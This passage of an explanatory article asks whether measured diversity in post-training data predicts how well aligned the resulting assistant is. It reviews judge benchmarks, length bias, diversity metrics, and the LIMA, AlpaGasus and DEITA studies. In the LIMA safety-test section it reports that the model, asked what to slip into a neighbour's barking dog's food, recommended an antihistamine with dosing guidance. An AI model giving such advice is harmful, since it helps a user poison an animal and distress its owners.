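# Does measured dataset diversity predict alignment quality after post-training?

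## What is dataset diversity, and how is it scored?

Dataset diversity is the variety of examples in a set of training data. In work on language models, the term mostly concerns post-training, when developers turn a model that continues text into an assistant that answers requests. Developers often argue that post-training data should be diverse because a model trained on many kinds of request will handle unfamiliar ones better. A diversity score is a number that a program computes from the dataset before training to measure its variety. If the developers are right, datasets with higher scores should yield better assistants.

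Testing whether dataset diversity predicts alignment quality requires a fair way to grade the assistants and a score that measures diversity rather than something correlated with it. Both are harder to find than one might expect.

### From pretrained model to assistant

A pretrained language model has learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text taken largely from the internet. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues observed in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that this aim differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Their paper describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into an assistant, InstructGPT, in three stages that are still the usual way to explain post-training.

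The work begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses to prompts. People also call this stage instruction tuning when the prompts are instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write the responses. The SFT dataset had about 13,000 prompts, some from users of OpenAI's programming interface and some written by the contractors.

Next comes preference data. The contractors saw between four and nine responses to the same prompt and ranked them from best to worst, over a set of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine responses give 36 judgements that one response is better than another. From these pairs the researchers trained a reward model, which takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a score r(x, y). For a pair in which the contractors preferred response y_w to response y_l, training minimises

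$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The quantity is small when the preferred response scores well above the other one.

A reward model's accuracy is the share of held-out pairs that it ranks the same way people did. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into groups and found that accuracy was 72.4% on the preferences of contractors whose rankings the model had trained on and 69.6% on those of other contractors. Both figures are close to the rate at which the contractors agreed with one another, which was only 72.6%.

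Finally, in reinforcement learning, the SFT model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the SFT model towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Later methods such as Direct Preference Optimization, which *InstructionCP* (2024) summarises, need no separate reward model and train directly on the preference pairs, so the question of how varied the pairs should be also applies to them.

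### How researchers grade the result

Ouyang and colleagues call a model aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. Studies of data diversity mostly measure helpfulness, and mostly by how well the model follows instructions. Most instructions, such as a request for a short story, have no single correct answer, so a judge has to compare responses. OpenAI paid people to do this, while most later work uses another language model, which is much cheaper.

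AlpacaEval is a common benchmark with a fixed list of 805 instructions (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, 2024). The model under test and a baseline model each answer every instruction, and a judge model outputs the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer. In that paper's version, GPT-4 Turbo was both baseline and judge. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, as a percentage, and a model compared with itself gets exactly 50%. MT-Bench uses multi-turn conversations, and a judge marks each answer out of ten. Arena-Hard draws on Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. According to *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), Arena-Hard's makers extracted 500 hard prompts from the site and had a GPT-4 judge compare each answer with a baseline answer.

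*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that strong models used as judges agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time on average across ordinary questions, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. Results on *JudgeBench* (2024), a test built to probe the judges themselves, are less reassuring. GPT-4o, prompted as in Arena-Hard to write its own answer before comparing the two it was given, scored from 50.65% in its weakest category to 75.00% in its strongest. Judges have improved since, but *FairJudge* (2026) still lists their robustness among the open challenges.

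The best documented fault is length bias, the judge's tendency to prefer longer responses whatever their content. Dubois and colleagues demonstrated it by comparing AlpacaEval's baseline model with itself after adding one line of instruction to the prompt. The model won 64.3% of the time when asked to answer with as much detail as possible, but 22.9% when asked to be as concise as possible. To correct for this, they fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from which model wrote the answer, how much longer it is than the baseline's, and how hard the instruction is. They then set the length term to zero and recompute the win rate. This narrowed the range in the same experiment to 41.9% to 51.6%, and brought the benchmark's ranking of models closer to that of Chatbot Arena's human voters.

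Length bias can make a study credit diversity for an effect of length. A method of choosing diverse examples may happen to choose examples with long responses. A model trained on them will write longer responses, and a judge biased toward long answers will give it a higher uncorrected win rate. *From Macro to Micro* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) even includes the average length of the examples in its table of diversity metrics, as one that rises with diversity.

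### Claiming diversity and measuring it

In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues made the early and influential claim that FLAN and T0, two large compilations of academic language tasks, were not diverse enough. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's 79% of the time. InstructGPT had the advantage of preference training, but the FLAN and T0 models also did slightly worse than the SFT model, which was fine-tuned on 13,000 prompts without preference training.

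Low diversity may explain FLAN's weaker results, but the figures offered in support show a mismatch between training and use. Classification and question answering, the staple of academic datasets, made up about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. A dataset of only brainstorming and creative writing might also have beaten FLAN, even though it would have been less diverse by any ordinary meaning of the word.

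In *Position: Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It*, Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024) found this looseness throughout machine learning. They reviewed 135 image and text datasets, published up to September 2022, whose creators presented them as more diverse. The creators explicitly justified the need for diverse data in only 52.9% of the papers. Some assumed a dataset was diverse because it was large. In 48.5% of cases, the creators trained a model on the new data and pointed to its performance. Zhao and colleagues think this tests the wrong thing, since a model can improve by learning shortcuts.

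They recommend borrowing two checks from the social sciences. A measure should agree with other measures of the same property (convergent validity), and it should not track unrelated properties (discriminant validity). Average length would fail the second check. The complaint still applied two years later, when *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) noted that it is not always clear which definition a paper uses.

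### Counting words

The oldest scores count vocabulary. The type-token ratio divides the number of distinct words in a text by the total number of words. "The cat sat on the mat" has six words, five of them distinct, for a ratio of 0.83. The n-gram ratio does the same with runs of n consecutive words:

$$R_n = \frac{\text{number of distinct } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

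Self-BLEU looks at overlap between texts. BLEU is a measure from machine translation of how many word sequences a text shares with a set of reference texts. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, had the idea of taking each text in a collection in turn and treating all the others as its references:

$$\text{Self-BLEU}(X) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \text{BLEU}(x,\, X \setminus \{x\})$$

A high Self-BLEU means low diversity. Zhu and colleagues built it to catch text generators that had collapsed into producing near-copies of a few sentences, and it suits that purpose. It is slow on a large training set because the running time grows with the square of the number of texts, as *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) points out.

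Li and colleagues list two more scores computed from the raw text. One is the entropy of the token frequencies, which is high when the dataset spreads its tokens evenly over a large vocabulary. The other is the ratio of the dataset's original size to its compressed size. They treat a higher ratio as a sign of greater diversity, which is odd, because repetitive text compresses more and one would expect a higher ratio to indicate less diversity.

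Lexical scores can also miss repetition across examples, which is a more basic weakness. *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (Yang, Nan and colleagues, 2025) compares eleven existing scores on dozens of datasets of 10,000 examples, most of them drawn from a pool of about 396,000. Because longer texts repeat more words and so have lower type-token ratios, the researchers computed the ratio on 30 tokens sampled from each example and averaged the results over the dataset. This average measures variety within examples but not between them. A dataset made of one example copied 10,000 times scored 0.887, higher than the 0.870 for a random draw of 10,000 examples from the pool.

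### Representations

To compare whole examples by meaning, researchers first convert each one into a list of numbers, or vector, called its representation. This is usually a text embedding, which a language model produces and which tends to place texts of similar meaning close together. Another option is the gradient, which describes how training on the example would change a given model's weights. Researchers can then measure the distance between any two vectors. The most common measure is cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles.

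The distances, and every score built on them, depend on how the text is represented. Yang and colleagues embedded the text with the model they were about to train, either LLaMA-3-8B or Qwen-2.5-7B. Their datasets included random draws of 10,000 examples from each of five public instruction collections. With the LLaMA embeddings, the average distance between examples was 0.578 for the WizardLM collection, the lowest of the five, and 0.605 for Alpaca. With the Qwen embeddings, WizardLM ranked third at 0.211 and Alpaca last at 0.189. Changing the embedding model therefore reversed which of the two collections scored as more diverse.

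Diversity scores also depend on less visible choices, such as which part of each example is embedded. Yang and colleagues embedded the first 256 tokens. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning*, embedded only the instructions, so two examples with the same instruction but quite different responses would count as identical. Zhao and colleagues advise computing any such score in several embedding spaces, chosen to suit the kind of diversity the dataset's creators have in mind. Few studies of instruction data do this.

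### Dispersion

A dataset has high dispersion when its examples lie far from one another. The plainest score of this sort adds up the distance Δ between every pair of examples:

$$D(X) = \sum_{i \neq j} \Delta(x_i, x_j)$$

Researchers often report the average distance instead of the sum, but both rank datasets of equal size the same way. The summed distance can score exact copies at the extremes higher than distinct examples in the middle. Suppose four examples lie on a line, two at position 0 and two at position 10. Counting each pair once, the distances add up to 40. Replacing one of the copies at 0 with a new example at position 3 lowers the sum to 37, even though the dataset now has three distinct examples instead of two.

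The nearest-neighbour distance avoids this. It takes each example's distance to the closest other example and averages:

$$N(X) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{i} \min_{j \neq i} \Delta(x_i, x_j)$$

In the calculation above it rises from 0 to 1.5 when the new example replaces the copy. It has the opposite fault, though, of reacting too violently to copies. Yang and colleagues made a dataset of 5,000 distinct examples with each one included twice. Its average pairwise distance was 0.634, the same as for 10,000 distinct examples drawn at random. Its nearest-neighbour distance was 0.001, against 0.606. Neither number is a sensible description of a dataset that is half as varied as it looks. (Log determinant distance, another score they tested, goes to minus infinity as soon as a dataset contains one exact duplicate.)

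Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, offer a more principled measure with its roots in ecology. Ecologists describe the diversity of a habitat by its effective number of species. A habitat with ten equally common species has an effective number of ten; if one of the ten makes up nearly all the animals, the effective number is close to one. Friedman and Dieng extend this to items that are partly similar. The user supplies a similarity function that gives 1 for identical items, and from it one builds a table K of the similarities between all n items. The score is then

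$$VS = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

where the λ's are the eigenvalues of K/n. For present purposes it is enough to know that these are non-negative numbers which add up to one, and which behave like the shares of the different species. If all n items are identical, one eigenvalue equals 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 1. If no item resembles any other, the shares are equal and the score is n. Two items with a similarity of 0.5 have eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25, which gives a score of about 1.75: rather less than two separate things.

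The Vendi Score handles copies well because a copy adds to the share of an existing item and does not erase the contribution of the others. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) introduces a family of variants that differ in a setting called the order. Low orders respond strongly to rare items, while an infinite order responds most to duplicates, so two papers that report a Vendi Score may have computed different quantities. Yang and colleagues used order 0.5 and reported values in the millions for datasets of 10,000 examples, where an effective number could not exceed 10,000. Their values can rank datasets but cannot be read as effective numbers, the interpretation that made the score attractive.

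Friedman and Dieng say that the score should be used alongside a measure of quality. The same is true of dispersion in general, because garbled text and stray fragments of foreign languages tend to lie far from everything else. Adding them to a dataset will usually raise its dispersion.

### Coverage

Coverage compares the chosen examples with a larger pool. It is high when every example in the pool has a close match among those chosen. The standard formula is the facility location function, from the problem of siting warehouses so that every customer has one nearby. Bukharin and colleagues write it, for a chosen set A and a pool V, as

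$$F(A) = \sum_{v \in V} \max_{a \in A} \text{sim}(a, v)$$

The score is found by taking each example's similarity to the most similar chosen example and adding these up over the whole pool, so a higher score means better coverage. Some papers use distances instead of similarities, which makes lower scores better. Yang and colleagues give the distance formula, but the values in their tables rise as coverage improves, so they appear to have used similarities.

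Cluster entropy is a coarser alternative. An algorithm sorts the pool into K groups of similar examples, and one notes the proportion p_k of the chosen examples that fall in each group:

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

The entropy is highest when the chosen examples spread evenly over all the groups.

Dispersion and coverage are different measures, and they can favor different selections from the same pool. Suppose the pool has examples at positions 0, 1, 2 and 10 on a line, and we can select two. Dispersion is the distance between the two picks. Coverage is the sum of the distances from each of the four examples to its nearest pick, so a lower total is better. Picking 0 and 10 gives the highest dispersion, but picking 1 and 10 gives better coverage, with a total of 2 instead of 3.

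| Picks | Distance between picks (higher is better) | Total distance from pool to nearest pick (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0 and 2 | 2 | 9 |
| 0 and 10 | 10 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 9 |
| 1 and 10 | 9 | 2 |
| 2 and 10 | 8 | 3 |

Maximising dispersion selects the examples at 0 and 10. Maximising coverage selects those at 1 and 10, because the example at 1 is in the middle of its group and represents its neighbours on both sides well. Both selections are reasonable. The selection also depends on the representation. If another embedding swapped the third and fourth examples, putting the third at 10 and the fourth at 2, both rules would select the third instead of the fourth, even though the examples themselves had not changed.

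The disagreement is slight with four points but can be extreme with real data. Yang and colleagues built one kind of dataset by taking the 10,000 examples with the greatest total distance from all the others. The average distance between these examples was 0.789, against 0.634 for a random draw. Their facility location score was about 214,000, against 299,000 for the random draw and 240,000 for a dataset made of 50 examples, each copied 200 times. By average distance, then, the 10,000 outliers were much more diverse than a random sample, but by facility location they were less diverse than 50 repeated examples. Even two dispersion scores can disagree, since the outliers had a higher average distance than the random draw but a lower nearest-neighbour distance (0.407 against 0.606), presumably because they lie far from the bulk of the pool but close to each other.

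NovelSum, the score that Yang and colleagues propose, is an attempt to combine distance with attention to where the pool is dense.

A random draw tends to score well on coverage because it roughly reproduces the proportions of the pool. In the same data, the random draw and the algorithm that maximises facility location both scored 299,000 to three significant figures, so an elaborate selection method may have very little room to improve on chance by this measure. Coverage is also measured relative to a particular pool. If the pool contains no medical questions, a subset can cover it perfectly without containing any.

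### Counting topics, tags and tasks

The remaining scores count categories. One way is to group instructions by topic and count the groups. Bukharin and colleagues used a parser to extract each instruction's main verb and its first object, so that "write a poem" and "write an essay" count as separate tasks, and counted the verb-noun pairs in a dataset. InsTag, which Li and colleagues describe, has a language model write short tags for each instruction, merges tags that mean the same thing, and counts the distinct tags. Instructions in Li and colleagues' data had about four tags on average, so tags describe an instruction in more detail than a single topic label does.

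Such counts can be explained without linear algebra, but they depend on how fine the categories are, which the count alone doesn't show. A thousand algebra problems count as one topic if the tagger has a single tag for "mathematics", but as more if it has separate tags for quadratic equations and systems of linear equations. Counts also ignore proportions unless they are combined with an entropy measure, so a dataset with 9,999 cooking questions and one tax question gets the same count as one split evenly between the two topics.

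### What "predicts" can mean

One way to choose among these scores is to set requirements for a good score. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* cites three: monotonicity (moving examples apart should raise the score), uniqueness (replacing a duplicate with something new should raise the score) and continuity (tiny changes in the data should not make the score jump). The summed distance fails uniqueness, as its fall from 40 to 37 showed. But a score could meet all three requirements and still have no bearing on how a trained model behaves. The other way is to ask which score predicts the model's behaviour, though researchers use "predict" for quite different findings.

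Correlation across datasets is the weakest evidence that a diversity score predicts model quality. Researchers compute the score of several datasets, train a model on each, and check whether higher scores go with better models. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the results follow a straight line. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. The Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so it measures only how well the two orderings agree. Dubois and colleagues chose Spearman to compare AlpacaEval with Chatbot Arena because the two scales are not linearly related.

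The gap between the two coefficients can be large when a few datasets are extreme. For example, if four datasets have diversity scores of 1, 2, 3 and 10, and their models perform at 2, 3, 1 and 10, the Pearson correlation is 0.94 but the Spearman correlation is only 0.40. Nearly all of the Pearson correlation comes from the one dataset that is far ahead on both measures. Among the other three, the most diverse produced the worst model. A researcher can get a high Pearson correlation in much the same way by including some deliberately terrible datasets, such as one made of copies. This is a legitimate test of whether a score can identify a terrible dataset, but it gives little evidence of whether the score can distinguish between two decent ones, which is the choice developers usually face.

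Correlation also does not show what caused the difference. Datasets from different sources differ in quality, length and resemblance to the test questions as well as in diversity, as FLAN and T0 illustrate. Careful studies control for some of these differences. Li and colleagues, for instance, compared datasets of equal size and had a single model rewrite every response to keep quality roughly even. The differences they could not control may still have affected the results.

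A more demanding test is to raise diversity on purpose and see whether the model improves compared with one trained on the same number of examples drawn at random from the same pool. If selecting for a high diversity score repeatedly beats this random baseline, the procedure is at least useful. Diversity still may not explain the improvement, because selecting for it changes other properties of the data too. Yang and colleagues first removed all examples shorter than 256 tokens because they had noticed that short examples were often low quality and tended to be outliers. Without that filter, a procedure that favors outliers would have selected the poor examples and failed because of their quality. Conversely, if the outliers happen to be long and elaborate, an improvement caused by those traits can be mistaken for an effect of diversity.

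In a strict forecast, a researcher fixes the score, applies it to datasets that played no part in its design, states which will produce the better model, and only then trains the models. Many scores have adjustable settings, such as the number of clusters or the order of the Vendi Score, and a designer can try different settings until the score correlates well with known results. A high correlation on those same datasets then partly reflects that tuning, so the score should be tested on new data, preferably with a different pool and a different model.

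Forecasting is also where a score would be useful. Yang and colleagues needed about an hour on eight high-end processors to train one model on 10,000 examples, but only about ten seconds on one processor to compute their own score from existing embeddings. At an hour per model, a developer with a handful of candidate datasets can train a separate model on each and compare the results. A score is much more useful when the models are far larger or there are thousands of candidate datasets.

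## What did LIMA and other small curated datasets show?

In May 2023, Zhou, Liu and colleagues, a group led by researchers at Meta, reported in *LIMA* that 1,000 well-chosen examples could turn a pretrained model into a competitive assistant. They attributed this partly to the diversity of their prompts. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), an introductory text, still credits LIMA's "fewer but more diverse examples" with reducing the risk of bias. However, Zhou and colleagues judged diversity by eye and did not compute a score for it.

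### How LIMA was built

LIMA (short for "Less Is More for Alignment") is Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model after SFT on exactly 1,000 examples, with no preference data or reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues used it to test what they call the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which style and format to use with people. If this is right, a small number of examples should be enough for alignment.

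The researchers wanted varied prompts, with responses in a uniform style. Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange (a network of question-and-answer communities), the how-to site wikiHow, and a Reddit forum for short fiction. The researchers wrote another 200 and took one example from each of 50 tasks in Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks.

| Source | Examples | Average prompt (tokens) | Average response (tokens) |
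|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 117 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other topics | 200 | 119 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 12 | 1,811 |
| Reddit fiction prompts | 150 | 34 | 274 |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 50 | 236 | 92 |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 40 | 334 |

LIMA sampled Stack Exchange for variety, so that the biggest communities would not dominate. For wikiHow, it first picked one of 19 categories and then an article within it. It also filtered for quality, requiring Stack Exchange answers to have a score of at least 10 from the site's users, run between 1,200 and 4,096 characters, and avoid the first person. Because LIMA selected for diversity and quality together, the success of the whole dataset doesn't show how much each contributed.

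### The human comparisons and the safety test

Crowd workers compared LIMA's responses with those of five other models on 300 prompts. They preferred LIMA's response or saw no significant difference in 65% of comparisons with OpenAI's DaVinci003, 58% with Google's Bard, 46% with Anthropic's Claude and 43% with GPT-4, all as of April 2023. These figures count ties in LIMA's favor. Against GPT-4, LIMA won only 18% of comparisons and lost 57%.

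The most useful comparison is with Alpaca, a dataset of about 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the same 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on it, and LIMA beat the resulting model 53% of the time and lost 26%. The base model was the same, so the difference must come from the fine-tuning. But the datasets differ in who wrote the responses, how long they are and how many are wrong, as well as in how varied the prompts are.

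LIMA's training set included 13 toxic or malicious prompts, with responses that partly or fully refused and explained why. In a very small safety test, LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 where the user had malicious intent. It did worst when the intent was implicit. When a user said that a neighbour's dog was barking at night and asked what to slip into its food, LIMA recommended an antihistamine and gave guidelines for the dose. Six safe responses out of ten are statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The test included no other model for comparison, so it does not show how much the 13 training examples helped or that diverse data makes a model safer.

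### Stack Exchange against wikiHow

The evidence on diversity comes from ablations, experiments that change one part of a method to measure its effect. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller, 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different sets of 2,000 examples. They sampled five responses to each test prompt and had ChatGPT grade each response's helpfulness from 1 to 6.

| Training data | Prompts | Responses | Average grade |
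|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, filtered | Varied | High quality | 3.83 |
| wikiHow | All "how to" questions | High quality | 3.49 |
| Stack Exchange, unfiltered | Varied | Mixed | 3.33 |

LIMA attributes the 0.34 gap between filtered Stack Exchange and wikiHow to diversity, and the 0.50 gap between filtered and unfiltered Stack Exchange to quality. The model trained on wikiHow, which has uniform prompts and good responses, also scored 0.16 higher than the one trained on unfiltered Stack Exchange. On these figures, a developer who had to choose between diversity and quality should have chosen quality.

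The diversity comparison has a problem that the researchers acknowledge, which is that two sources can differ in many ways at once. wikiHow's prompts are about a tenth as long as Stack Exchange's and its responses more than three times as long. One site publishes edited articles and the other publishes answers to a particular person's question, which is closer to what an assistant does. There may even be a mundane technical cause. The training procedure cut off any text beyond 2,048 tokens, and with an average response of 1,811 tokens some wikiHow articles probably lost their endings. (Length bias, at least, is an unlikely culprit. A model trained on wikiHow should write longer responses, and a biased judge would have given it higher grades.)

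It is also unclear whether a diversity score would have ranked the two sources in the order the researchers assumed. wikiHow has over 240,000 articles, on topics as different as omelettes and car repairs. Its prompts are alike in form, but a program that counts topics or verb-object pairs might well find as much variety there as on Stack Exchange. Even if a score did rate Stack Exchange as more diverse, the experiment would test that score on only one pair of datasets, so any other property that Stack Exchange has more of, such as prompt length, would "predict" the result equally well.

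In the ablation on size, increasing the filtered Stack Exchange data from 2,000 examples to 32,000 brought no improvement. Zhou and colleagues conclude that performance depends on prompt diversity with high-quality responses, and that quantity alone does little. However, they never tested increasing size and diversity together. The larger dataset also almost certainly covered more distinct topics, so a count of topics would have risen while the model's grades stayed flat.

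LIMA's experiment with multi-turn conversations is a stronger sign that variety matters, although that part of the paper is not about variety. None of the 1,000 training examples was a multi-turn conversation, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten live conversations. After the researchers added 30 conversations and retrained the model, it failed on 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Adding a missing kind of example clearly helped with that kind of task, but a diversity score based on the average distance between examples would barely have changed, because only about 6% of the pairs in the enlarged dataset include one of the new conversations.

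### AlpaGasus: quality with no regard for diversity

Two months after LIMA, *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of all 52,002 responses in Alpaca from 0 to 5 and kept the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5. Unlike LIMA, it made no attempt to collect varied prompts.

LLaMA models trained on this subset beat models trained on all of Alpaca on four sets of test instructions, with GPT-4 as judge. Three human participants who compared the 13-billion-parameter versions on 160 prompts also favored the filtered data, though less strongly. The model trained on it won 63 times, tied 64 times and lost 33 times. But on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the larger model scored lower with the filtered data (46.12) than with the full set (47.89).

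Chen and colleagues also trained models on 9,000 examples drawn at random from Alpaca. These models were clearly worse than those trained on the filtered data, even though the random subset probably had coverage at least as good. The paper did not compute diversity scores, but random draws do well on coverage, and a filter for accuracy may thin out whole categories in which the responses are often wrong. The result does not show that diversity is useless, since the filtered subset may still have been quite varied. Bukharin and colleagues later compared selection on quality alone with selection on quality and diversity together.

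AlpaGasus also casts doubt on how general LIMA's plateau is. Chen and colleagues trained models on 3,000, 6,000 and 9,000 of their high-scoring examples. The model trained on 9,000 did best on all four tests, and matching the model trained on the full Alpaca data took about 6,000.

### DEITA: a filter for near-copies

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, tested diversity more carefully than either. Their method, DEITA, scores each example for complexity and quality and ranks the examples by the product of the two scores. It then works down the list, adding an example only if it is sufficiently different from all those already chosen.

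To get the complexity score, they had ChatGPT rewrite an instruction five times, making it harder each time, and then rank all six versions. They trained a small LLaMA model to reproduce these scores and applied it to the whole pool. They got the quality score the same way, except that ChatGPT repeatedly improved a response instead of making an instruction harder.

The filter uses LLaMA embeddings to compare each candidate with the nearest example already chosen, and applies a threshold of 0.9. The paper states the rule as "keep the example if the cosine distance is below 0.9", which would admit near-copies and reject unusual examples. The number is presumably a similarity, in which case the rule works as intended. The filter favours dispersion, but it only sets a minimum distance and does not seek out the most distant examples.

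One of their experiments tests the distance filter on its own. They used two pools of examples, a stronger one with about 300,000 from the training data of leading open models and a weaker one with about 100,000 from Alpaca and similar collections. In each pool they kept only examples whose combined complexity and quality score was close to the pool's average, so that no selection method could score higher by finding much better examples. From what remained they selected 6,000 examples at random, by the distance filter, or by a rule that adds an example only if it brings a new InsTag tag. They trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on each selection and graded it on MT-Bench.

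| How the 6,000 examples were selected | Stronger pool | Weaker pool |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.82 | 4.34 |
| By new tags | 6.10 | 4.46 |
| By distance filter | 6.17 | 4.68 |

The filter raised scores by 0.35 points out of ten in one pool and 0.34 in the other. Of the studies discussed here, this study comes closest to a fair test of diversity, because it compares a deliberate increase with a random baseline of the same size while holding quality roughly steady. Selecting on the quality score alone added 0.35 points in the stronger pool and 0.74 in the weaker one, so diversity mattered about as much as quality where most of the data was already good, and less than half as much where it was not.

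MT-Bench has only 80 questions, and Liu and colleagues give a single score for each method with no margin of error, so the 0.07 difference between the filter and the tags in the stronger pool means very little. The filter, as described, also works down a list sorted by complexity and quality. If it did so in this experiment, it would have picked slightly better examples than the random draw, even within the restricted pool.

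The filter's results also depended on which model produced the embeddings. With LLaMA embeddings, the filter beat the baseline at every threshold tried between 0.8 and 0.9, but performance fell sharply as the threshold changed when the embeddings came from E5, a model built to capture the meaning of text. Liu and colleagues speculate that LLaMA's embeddings reflect something about how the model will learn from the data as well as what the text means. A simpler explanation may be that a threshold of 0.9 corresponds to a different degree of similarity in each embedding space. In either case, a developer who applied the same filter with a reputable embedding model could have concluded that diversity does not help.

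The complete method did better, with an MT-Bench score of 6.46 against 5.84 for a random 6,000 examples from the stronger pool. The same base model trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples scored only 4.29. The comparison is uneven because LIMA had a sixth as much data, but it suggests that careful curation for diversity cannot always make up for a small dataset. Training on the 6,000 examples that ChatGPT rated highest, the selection method used in AlpaGasus, gave a score of 5.61, slightly worse than random selection. ChatGPT tends to give most examples similar ratings, and a pool that is already good may contain few weak examples for such a filter to remove.

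### The longest responses

One of Liu and colleagues' baselines suggests that response length may explain these results. In the weaker pool, selecting the 6,000 longest responses gave an MT-Bench score of 5.65, compared with 5.67 using their trained quality scorer.

In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on 1,000 Alpaca examples chosen only for having the longest responses. Over five sets of test instructions, with GPT-4 as judge, this model beat one trained on LIMA's data 46.3% of the time and lost 28.3% of the time. It also beat a model trained on the 1,000 Alpaca examples that ChatGPT had rated highest. The two selections from Alpaca hardly overlapped, and ChatGPT had given most of the longest examples a mediocre score of 3.5.

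This is a rival to the diversity explanation because the selection rule ignores what the prompts are about. If a thousand long answers from an unremarkable dataset can match a thousand that researchers chose for variety, LIMA's success may be due more to its detailed responses than to its varied prompts.

The advantage was less consistent on other base models and tests. The table gives each model's uncorrected AlpacaEval win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, followed by its MT-Bench score.

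| 1,000 training examples | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, highest rated | 2.69% / 3.63 | 4.87% / 4.70 | 4.91% / 6.06 |
| LIMA | 2.74% / 3.95 | 5.64% / 5.18 | 6.76% / 6.18 |
| Alpaca, longest | 3.16% / 3.96 | 4.80% / 5.32 | 7.13% / 5.80 |

LIMA's data does better on AlpacaEval with Llama-2-13B and on MT-Bench with Mistral, and the gaps elsewhere are mostly small. It would be fairer to call the two datasets roughly equal than to say that length gave better results.

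Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether the judges simply preferred longer answers. They forced the models trained on the full Alpaca set and on its highest-rated examples to write responses of similar length, and the judges still preferred the model trained on long examples. That model also won 71.0% of 425 comparisons with the full Alpaca model in a human study whose evaluators were told to ignore length. These controls did not include LIMA, but the LIMA model already wrote responses of about the same length in the head-to-head comparison, so length bias is a poor explanation for its defeat there.

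Length doesn't fully explain what makes training data good, either. LIMA's training examples are on average more than twice as long as the thousand longest in Alpaca, so LIMA should have won if only length mattered. No one showed that those thousand Alpaca examples lacked variety. Alpaca's creators had tried to make the dataset varied, and its longest responses may cover many topics.

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues had GPT-3.5 criticise and rewrite the 1,000 long responses but left the instructions unchanged. The AlpacaEval win rate with Llama-2-7B rose from 3.16% to 6.00%, even though the model's answers became slightly shorter. Any diversity score computed from the instructions alone, as in Bukharin and colleagues' work, would be identical for the original and rewritten datasets.

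### Later base models

Later tests with newer base models have qualified the claim that a thousand examples are enough, but they bear only indirectly on diversity. *RAISE* (2025), which proposes a method for choosing examples during training, includes an experiment that trains Llama-3.1-8B on Tulu 3, a newer and better instruction dataset. Training on a selected 1% of the data did worse than training on all of it, but training on 5% chosen by the best selection methods did slightly better. The paper concludes that "less is more" holds strongly for poor data and less so for good data, where most examples are useful.

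*What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) also questions the superficial alignment hypothesis. It accepts that much of alignment is a matter of style, but argues that the ability to reason may be less superficial than earlier findings implied.

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B separately on LIMA's 1,000 examples, 1,000 school mathematics problems, and 1,000 questions that require several steps of reasoning. Each specialised model did far better than the LIMA model on its own type of question, even though a thousand mathematics problems are much less diverse than LIMA by any ordinary measure. LIMA would probably be the better dataset for tasks such as writing a stand-up routine or giving advice to a parent. A dataset's diversity score is the same whatever the model is for, so it cannot predict which dataset will train the better model unless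 one also knows the model's purpose.

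## Do diversity scores explain why some datasets train better models than others?

LIMA compared only two sources and did not compute a diversity score for either. Other studies have scored several datasets and checked whether the more diverse ones trained better models. How informative such a study is depends largely on how many other differences between the datasets it controls for.

### Counting intentions with InsTag

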